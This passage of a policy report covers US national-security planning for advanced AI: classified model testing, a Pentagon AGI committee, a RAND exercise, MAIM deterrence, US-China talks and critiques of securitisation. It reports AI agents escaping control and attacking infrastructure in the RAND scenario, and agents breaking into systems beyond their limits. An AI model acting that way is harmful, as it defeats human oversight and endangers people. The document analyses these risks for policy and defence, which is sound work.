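| Energy Department, Homeland Security Department and AI Safety Institute | Plan future classified tests of chemical and biological risk, in consultation with the Defense Department | 22 May 2025 |
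| Energy Department | Set up a pilot project able to run classified chemical and biological tests | 21 July 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute and Energy Department | Each send the president a first annual report on its findings | 21 July 2025 |
| Homeland Security Department | Supply information on threats and help other agencies interpret results | Continuing |

The AI Safety Institute handled unclassified tests and was the companies' main point of contact. Agencies with weapons knowledge and security clearances handled the classified tests and had to send the institute their results within 30 days. The Energy Department was also supposed to test modified versions of models where appropriate, which makes sense because a thief could modify a stolen model.

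The institute's tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and two abilities closer to loss of control: behaving maliciously without human direction, and automating the development of other dangerous models. Biden's testing orders would have helped officials see a danger coming, but they did not tell any agency what to do if an AI system had already escaped control.

Every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office. By then Trump had rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had called for NSM-25, but the memorandum lasted until June 2026.

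Classified cyber testing survived the end of NSM-25 best. In EO 14409, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. A president can't abolish the NSA's AI Security Center by order, because Congress has written it into law. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Congress has since told the centre to produce guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. CAISI still tests models.

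Neither EO 14409 nor the public text of NSPM-11 has an equivalent of the orders on nuclear, chemical and biological tests. The Energy Department's laboratories can continue testing without an order, but they no longer have a presidential deadline or a duty under NSM-25 to report to the president each year. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the researcher Theo Bearman asks the government to consider these weapons when it decides which models to treat as covered frontier models. O'Brien proposes a reserve of experts with security clearances whom agencies could call in during an emergency such as a loss of control. Having cleared experts ready would matter because clearances can take months and such an emergency might be over in days.

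### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

Congress has given the Pentagon a more direct order to think about AI systems that do not exist yet. The order is in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026, which took effect on 18 December 2025. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that House and Senate negotiators had kept the provision in their compromise version of the bill.

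The law required the secretary of defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance. The committee's main duty is to write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any existing AI, up to and including AGI. It must also forecast how the technology will develop and how America's adversaries will use it, and work out how its use would affect commanders in the field.

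Part of the committee's mandate comes close to covering loss of control. The committee must assess whether people can override AI systems by technical or other means, and describe the safeguards that would keep "appropriate human decision making". The law does not mention a plan for a system that has stopped responding to its operators. Two of the committee's six duties are about adversaries.

The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The unclassified part of the report must be public. The report is due one day before the earliest deadline for the Super Intelligence Force's recommendations, so Clayton's group could have the Pentagon's findings but little time to use them. The committee's legal mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

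Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed or had met. This proves little, because the Pentagon does not have to announce either. They were more worried about resources. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, its members are among the busiest people in the department, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. The members could easily leave the work to subordinates who know how to write a report that satisfies Congress but have no power to settle disputes.

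Outside pressure may keep the committee going but also shift its focus towards competition with China. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to Hegseth to stress the committee's importance to that competition (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He wanted it to identify China's most influential AI figures and to study what sabotage of frontier models might look like, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). These are useful questions, but a committee that answered only them would neglect the dangers from America's own systems.

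The same act also covers models that the Pentagon already uses. A team under its central AI office must develop a standard method for assessing them by June 2027 and assess the major systems by January 2028. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems might have far fewer users. A planning tool that 40 officers used to prepare for a war with China could fall outside the requirement.

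Their review of the House and Senate drafts of the 2027 act lists no second committee on future AI. The closest provisions cover the reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Defense Department. Other provisions cover autonomous weapons and adversaries' AI.

### Rehearsing a loss of control

A crisis exercise can show what a government lacks before a real crisis. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four two-hour runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise they held over two months from the spring of 2025. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

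The exercise opens with a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents did it and that no one controls them. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

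The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to stop a further attack, perhaps on Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The government could not easily do both. A president who wrongly blamed China might send warships towards it in the first week and then need its engineers' help in the second.

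Smith and colleagues therefore highlighted "no-regret" measures, which make sense whoever is behind an attack. The players suggested stronger cyber defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, ways to isolate infected data centres, and plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted backup systems for food, finance and health care, a channel to Beijing set up in advance, and the ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly. Many noted that AI companies employ the people best able to do that analysis.

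The players were much less sure how to fight the agents themselves. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Some thought civilians should help by smashing infected machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario assumed.

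The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the scenario. Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from donors who also support efforts to reduce catastrophic AI risk, although it says donors do not influence its findings. The practical gaps are harder to dismiss. Whatever causes a crisis, it is a problem if people who have run government departments do not know how to shut down one dangerous group of machines without shutting down all of them.

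*AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a workshop organised by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, reaches a similar conclusion. Its main finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The US Army's exercise at the Pentagon in April 2026 was narrower. Senior officers and company executives worked on how AI could improve cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). An earlier Army exercise had led to a project for bringing models to troops and automating budgets and supply chains. Unlike RAND's exercise, in which AI was the attacker, both Army exercises were mainly about using AI as a tool.

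### Whether planning drains attention from present threats

Senior generals who spend time on AGI have less time for Chinese hackers and for the AI that the military uses today. The Pentagon already has trouble overseeing the AI it uses. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. A critic might say that the department should fill the other seven posts before it convenes its top officers to discuss AGI, which nobody has built.

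The vacancies are a failure, but there is no sign that planning for AGI caused them. In February the deadline for setting up the steering committee was still weeks away. A more plausible reason for the neglect of oversight is that Hegseth's January strategy gave priority to speed. The planning has also taken very little time so far. The committee only has to meet four times a year, and a RAND exercise takes an afternoon.

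Much of the preparation would also help with threats that exist now. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is better protected against Russian hackers, criminal gangs and runaway AI agents. Faster ways to trace an attack would also help against all three. Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that increasingly advanced AI will transform militaries and economies whether or not companies reach AGI soon. After the breach of Hugging Face, AI agents that act outside their limits are no longer purely hypothetical.

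This reply does not cover everything on the list. Rules for fighting an autonomous AI or a study of its psychology would be of little use if no such system appeared, so the case for them depends on how likely loss of control is. A few studies cost so little that even a small chance of it would justify them. Gladstone's licensing agency is much harder to defend this way, because it would slow American developers every year, whether or not the danger was real.

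## The case for deterrence and agreements between rival powers

However well a country prepares at home, it cannot inspect or switch off an AI system that a rival is building. A licensing agency in Washington, for example, would have no power over a laboratory in Beijing. Even a country with a comfortable lead could suffer if its rival lost control of a system. People who focus on this problem think safety depends on what rivals do to each other or agree with each other. Some want each side to threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. Others want the two governments to warn each other of accidents and accept some limits. The two approaches can work together, since a threat can give a government a reason to negotiate.

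### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for deterrence comes from "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a technology executive. They use "superintelligence" as researchers do, not as the US government does. They named their plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

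*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning behind deterrence. If only one country had superintelligence, it could design new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, perhaps including defences that made their nuclear missiles useless. The rivals could not rely on its promise never to use that power. If the country lost control of the superintelligence, they would be in danger anyway. So a government that saw a rival's project nearing success would want to wreck it, whichever outcome it feared.

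A state that wanted to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence would probably have the means. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. If every government expects such sabotage from its rivals, none has much to gain from making a bid.

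The trigger for sabotage under MAIM is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that AI systems carry out entirely on their own. Sabotage would be justified, for example, if Chinese intelligence discovered that an American company had 100,000 AI agents designing its next model while the human engineers read a weekly summary. A company whose programmers use AI to write code faster would not be a target.

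*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a response that is meant to start with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks, and use physical attacks only as a last resort. A spy agency might begin by quietly corrupting a training run so that it fails and the engineers blame a bug. The physical attacks would be missile strikes on the data centre. The plan also recommends building data centres in rural areas, where an attack could avoid killing civilians, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

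Each side must be able to see what the other is doing. Spies would track the other country's chips, computing power and data centres, and the work of its leading scientists. Hendrycks and Khoja would like governments to later add location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They also want states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation.

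This last request is awkward for American security agencies because Trump has told them to help companies protect data centres and models from foreign spies. Many defences against Chinese theft would also protect against Chinese sabotage. An official who believed in MAIM would have to deliberately leave some American projects open to attack, and it is hard to imagine anyone defending that before Congress.

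### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including clear warning, a clear line that nobody may cross, and weapons that survive a first strike. A missile launch, for example, is unmistakable, and early-warning systems can usually identify who fired. They think AI deterrence lacks four of the seven features and may lack the other three. One of those three is control, because an advanced AI system might act without orders, whereas a warhead cannot launch itself.

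The hardest problem is seeing what a rival is doing. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture will not show whether people or AI agents are doing the research inside. Chips and buildings are also a poor guide to progress, because a better algorithm can get the same result from less hardware. AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It might also fail to notice a new model design that needed few chips, and so do nothing.

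Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such mistakes could start a conflict, but they blame the race itself, arguing that governments would spy on each other's projects and prepare to disrupt them even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They are probably right, but this only means that their plan did not create the danger. To reduce it, governments would need much better ways of checking on each other, and some of the tools for this do not exist yet.

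The red line is also less clear than a missile launch. Suppose AI systems do 40 percent of a company's research in the spring, 60 percent in the summer and 90 percent by the winter. No single event that year resembles a launch, so a rival has no obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But a national blackout is obvious to everyone, whereas a rival could easily miss the week in which the last human researchers stopped making decisions.

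Even a clear red line may come too late if a recursion is fast. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the plan against the standard conditions for deterrence. Abecassis argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines once they had ways to verify them. Both timelines are forecasts, but a government that feared the shorter one would have a reason to attack on weak evidence. Its rival, knowing this, would have a reason to attack first.

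Dispersed computing would weaken the threat further. Saboteurs can now target a few enormous sites, but Wildeford and Delaney note that developers may learn to spread training over many smaller ones or put it in hardened bunkers. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missile attacks would remain and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore looks most workable in the near term. Its defenders partly agree, and hope it will hold for some years while states build a more stable system with better verification.

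### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics rely too much on the nuclear comparison. Mutual assured destruction depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds. A saboteur does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried it out. They think American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer comparison.

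One weakness of that comparison is that Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than a nuclear war, in which case the threat of sabotage would not be credible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an earlier proposal that uses deterrence in the opposite way, with states threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacked their essential AI infrastructure so that rival AI powers could coexist.

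A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why the nuclear balance may not carry over. Take a country that is thinking about a nuclear first strike. Let p be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and C the cost of acting at all. The strike is worth making only if the prize is larger than:

(C + (1 − p) × D) / p

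If C is 10 and D is 100, an attacker with an even chance of success needs a prize worth more than 120. If the chance falls to one in ten, the prize must be worth more than 1,000. When the enemy's missiles are almost certain to survive an attack, no realistic prize is big enough, and both countries are safer if they wait.

In the model's version of the AI race, a leader that succeeds dominates the country that waited, and a leader that loses control brings disaster on both. Waiting therefore doesn't protect a country, so fear of catastrophe does little to hold either one back. This conclusion assumes that the first country to build such a system gains absolute dominance, which Wildeford and Delaney doubt. They put China only about six months behind the United States, and think it could steal an American model or protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep them usable. If the gap stays that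 small, both countries have less to gain from racing and less reason for sabotage.

MAIM is meant to deter countries from racing, but the threat of sabotage may not be enough. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a country loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged. If a government thinks it has an even chance of escaping sabotage, it can expect to win half the time by racing, and otherwise to end up roughly where it would have been if it had stopped.

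Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow such a government down, because it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. They add that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures against it. But deterrence would then depend mostly on those stronger measures, which are also the most likely to start a war.

### A Manhattan Project, or a way to live with the risk

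Some people want America to build superintelligence through a government crash programme instead, a "Manhattan Project" named after the secret effort that produced the first atomic bombs. In 2025 Semafor reported that technology leaders were warning against such a race. By MAIM's logic, a Manhattan Project for AI would be close to the worst choice, because it would reveal a bid for dominance and concentrate the work in obvious targets. Secrecy would offer little protection, since Soviet spies got into the original project and a modern one would need data centres that satellites can see.

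The case for going ahead anyway is that MAIM would freeze the current balance of power. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States protects its projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines. It would keep open the possibility of an American victory, but it would also frighten China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

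Two of Rehman's co-authors have since worked on ways to make both racing and sabotage less tempting. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a different lesson from the Cold War, when each superpower became harder to disarm. They would make the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

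It is hard to make an assurance that a rival will believe. Foreign governments' greatest fear may be that the United States would use a decisive lead to threaten their countries' survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling". American promises alone are unlikely to remove that fear, and Hendrycks and Khoja say Russia would take no comfort from a promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. A country might do better to accept limits that outsiders can check, but this raises the same verification problem as MAIM.

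### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the United States and China have been much more modest than any of these plans. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and soon afterwards China confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considers the start of this institution-building one of the summit's profound but less noticed achievements.

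The leaders also planned a Board of Trade, but it deals with "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* concludes that this seems to exclude AI, advanced chips and military technology.

When Xi visited the White House in September, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents and to hold a continuing dialogue on AI. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese state media have continued to use the term "AI". A Xinhua report from just before the summit, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI during trade consultations.

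Bessent has given the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. On 10 November he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

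The incident channel may be the most useful part. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government portal, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might well have taken the intrusion for an American attack. A prompt call from Washington would give them a reason to wait before responding, even though it would not prove the intrusion was an accident. The players in RAND's loss-of-control exercise wanted a similar channel for much the same reason.

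It is unclear whether the U.S.-China dialogue on AI has begun. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Bessent then said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but there was no public sign of a separate session between officials. Veja reported that the details of the incident channel were still to be settled. Unless officials met without announcing it, the deadline was kept only if the summit counts as a meeting of the dialogue.

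Trump's remarks limit how far the talks can go. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership. In Shenzhen, Veja reported, he told other leaders that AI was almost entirely positive but needed caution, and that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation to stifle it. An incident channel is compatible with that position because it does not restrict what either country builds. MAIM's more stable forms, which include inspections and enforcement, are much harder to reconcile with it.

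### Human control of military decisions

The Shenzhen meeting produced one commitment about weapons. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The quotations come from a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

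In a clash between two navies' drones in a disputed strait, a rule covering "any" military decision would require an officer to approve the first shot. A rule covering only "major" operations might not apply until the skirmish had grown into a battle, when it could be too late to stop it. Either rule would cover a nuclear launch, although Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks that Reuters quoted. He also did not say what counts as involvement, so the term could include an officer who has four seconds to approve a target on a screen, which is hardly enough time to make a decision.

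China's public version also differs. Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the quoted words, Xi does not mention military operations, but he comes closer than Bessent to naming loss of control as a danger in its own right.

### How China's security bodies see loss of control

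Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, so his words carry more weight with the military than an ordinary diplomatic phrase would. They are still weak evidence of what Chinese generals and intelligence officers believe. An assessment from Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and says that the May summit brought the subject into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. The People's Liberation Army or the Ministry of State Security may see the matter quite differently from academics.

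Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if the people who would carry out or suffer the sabotage understand the danger in roughly the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja say that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones. This is a sensible assumption for a military planner, who would rather overestimate a rival than be surprised, but it is a weaker basis for predicting that China would risk a war to stop an American project, or would recognise an American threat as a reason to stop its own. The incident channel needs less agreement, because an officer in Beijing can act on a warning about an escaped AI agent without sharing American views about superintelligence.

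## The case against treating AI as a security matter

Officials who want to win the AI race, prepare for catastrophe or deter Beijing mostly assume that defence and intelligence agencies belong at the centre of AI policy. Critics think that giving these agencies such a role creates new dangers. Some engineers and lawyers say that talk of catastrophe distracts from the mistakes AI already makes in war. Other critics would rather strengthen hospitals, power grids and laboratories than try to limit who has powerful models. Civil-liberties groups, and some researchers who themselves worry about catastrophe, fear that a president or a general could use AI to escape everyone else's control. Because these critics have different concerns, a policy that reassured some of them could alarm others.

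### How an issue becomes a security issue

Scholars of international relations use the word "securitisation" for the process by which someone in authority declares an issue a threat to survival and, if enough people accept the claim, moves it out of the ordinary politics of public argument, legislation and budgets. Leaders can then act by decree and in secret, and anyone who asks for evidence may look reckless. Emergency action bypasses ordinary politics even when the threat is real. For example, a government that closes its borders overnight to stop an epidemic may save many lives, but it does so without a vote.

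In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention. It responds to harm that officials expect but have not yet seen, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. An executive order that stopped a company from selling a model because criminals might misuse it would have all three marks, while a fine on a hospital that ignored a known software flaw would have none.

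The US government has already done something similar. *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay by Leicht, describes how the administration felt left out of decisions about Anthropic's Fable 5 and imposed export controls that took the model off the market. Officials accepted its release only after several rounds of negotiation, in which Anthropic showed them how its filters made the model refuse dangerous requests. They also told OpenAI to delay the release of its 5.6 models. Leicht says no law gave officials authority over such decisions. He thinks the companies went along partly because they feared harsher measures and partly because their own products alarmed them.

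Treating AI as a security matter could also distort work on catastrophic risk. When UK AISI changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus, because security often implies an attacker. A model that escapes its developer involves no attacker, so officials trained to look for enemies might neglect it. The Super Intelligence Force's first action is some evidence against this worry, since it responded to the visa applications from Anthropic's model.

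### Unreliable AI in targeting

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race and of "existential" AI has allowed companies to replace established safety engineering with looser methods of their own. Heidy Khlaaf worked on safety in nuclear, defence and aviation systems before she joined OpenAI. She is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry.

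In the older discipline, society decides how much risk it will accept from a particular use of a technology, and engineers must show that the system stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed the risks people accept in everyday life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts in a democracy should calculate the risk and leave the limit to society. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now calculate the risk and also set the limit. Under Pentagon contracts described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies even forecast the dangers of their own future products.

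Khlaaf and West also object to tests of general capability. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general. By the same logic, a high score on a set of puzzles is poor evidence that a model can tell a barracks from a clinic.

Engineers grade safety systems by how often they fail when needed. The lowest of four standard grades allows failure 1 to 10 percent of the time, and the highest allows at most 0.01 percent. Khlaaf told PBS that an investigation two years earlier had found that the accuracy of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, was as low as 30 percent in some situations. That figure is old, and it is not equivalent to a failure rate because a person may catch a wrong identification before anyone fires. Even so, a system with that record would fall far short of the standards Khlaaf used to work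 with.

Errors also add up when one program feeds another. One might translate an intercepted call, another match the speaker to a name, and a third find his house. If each is right nine times in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf describes an Israeli case in which a language model mistranslated the Arabic for "payment" as "payload", and people ended up on a target list. Someone caught the mistake, but she doubts that staff would usually catch such errors in wartime, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it.

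Speed makes AI targeting harder to check. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, or about 340 a day. The paper calls on governments to test models together with the data, staff and time pressure involved in using them, since a model that does well in a quiet laboratory may do badly when an officer has seconds to judge each suggestion. It adds that laws on "catastrophic" AI risk have tended to cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but leave out targeting tools.

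The February strike on the Iranian girls' school in Minab is the most important case for this argument. The details come from anonymous officials who told Bloomberg about the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Years earlier, US intelligence had correctly classified the site as part of a military compound. By 2019 an analyst had noticed changes there but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven had helped to cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and that nobody from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm reviewed the site. Shoker and Dorsey note that the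 Pentagon's civilian-protection centre had shrunk from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

People who want AI in the armed forces can reply that humans failed at Minab, by letting the database go out of date, cutting the staff and setting the pace, and that better AI might have saved the children. Nothing in the reporting shows that software chose the school on its own, and Khlaaf herself calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The company has since added a tool that rechecks old intelligence, and an anonymous source says the tool has already found anomalies.

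A later test weakens that defence. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, showed several models satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials when told the images were real, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The test was much simpler than real targeting and does not show what happened in February. But the photographs showed a wall separating the school from the military compound, so an out-of-date database cannot explain these errors.

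Hegseth's January strategy supports Khlaaf and West's claim that the AI race has lowered standards. They have less evidence against people who fear catastrophe. Harris and colleagues wanted more controls on AI, and testing for bioweapons doesn't prevent anyone from testing targeting software. Khlaaf's deeper objection is that talk of AI agents "going rogue" lets companies avoid responsibility for attacks they trained and told the agents to carry out.

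### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that people will misuse AI, but doubt that governments can prevent this through nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands. Nonproliferation worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. But the basic methods for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones.

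In their view, then, restrictions gain a government a few months at most, and a government that wants more time must keep adding to them. It might begin by delaying one model, then ban open-weight models, then require a licence for every release. A technical advance that made training much cheaper could still make all these restrictions ineffective, and the damage would be worse if the government had neglected other defences in the meantime.

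They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. A would-be poisoner who gets instructions for making a virus from an AI model still has to buy genetic material, find equipment and learn laboratory skills that are hard to pick up from text. A supplier that screens its orders can stop him whether the instructions came from a model or a library. In their 2025 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they made resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of measure:

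- protection for democratic institutions and civil society;
- the technical and policy skills that effective defences require;
- measures that help however AI develops;
- measures that assume AI remains under human control.

Critics' best evidence comes from computer security. For years, free software has found flaws in programs on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use it too, but defenders gained more because they knew their own systems better. In an earlier dispute, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages. Courts and later officials undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

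Leicht thinks the comparison with encryption fails. Encryption was easy to copy and hard to police, whereas advanced AI depends on expensive chips and enormous data centres that a government can control. Officials could even use the best models to monitor everyone else's, so a lockdown might last. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan are answering, objects that AI develops abilities its makers did not expect, and that a hospital cannot easily prepare for a kind of attack nobody has thought of.

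Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that resilience depends on many agencies working well together, which the US government is bad at. A recommendation alone will not get a rural hospital with two computer technicians to rebuild its defences in three months. The choice between resilience and restriction is therefore less stark than it looks. They say that pre-deployment evaluation, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and they rank a voluntary scheme low on their scale of extraordinary measures. EO 14409 set up roughly such a scheme soon afterwards.

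Their argument still leaves security agencies plenty of work. A water company needs to know which flaws foreign hackers are exploiting, and the NSA may be the first to find out. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, agencies should put more effort into helping such organisations and less into deciding who may have a model. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post that rejects their premise, partly accepts their policies, but on the grounds that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

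Events in 2026 have supported their warning that government demands would grow. The export controls on Fable 5 came within three months of an order that stressed voluntary cooperation, a contradiction that Shoker and Dorsey also noticed. But resilience is a much weaker answer to a disaster that a society cannot recover from. If an engineered virus could spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine, even a few months' delay would be valuable.

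### Power without accountability

Biden issued NSM-25 with a framework that banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC objects that Trump's NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum without providing a new framework to protect rights. It also points out that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the law, including the Constitution, also protects noncitizens such as permanent residents.

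Detailed rules on surveillance matter more with AI because surveillance used to require a lot of people. An analyst might need days to read one person's messages from the past month, while a model could read those of a whole city. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance, but without detailed rules, the officials who want to use a new tool will often decide for themselves whether its use is lawful.

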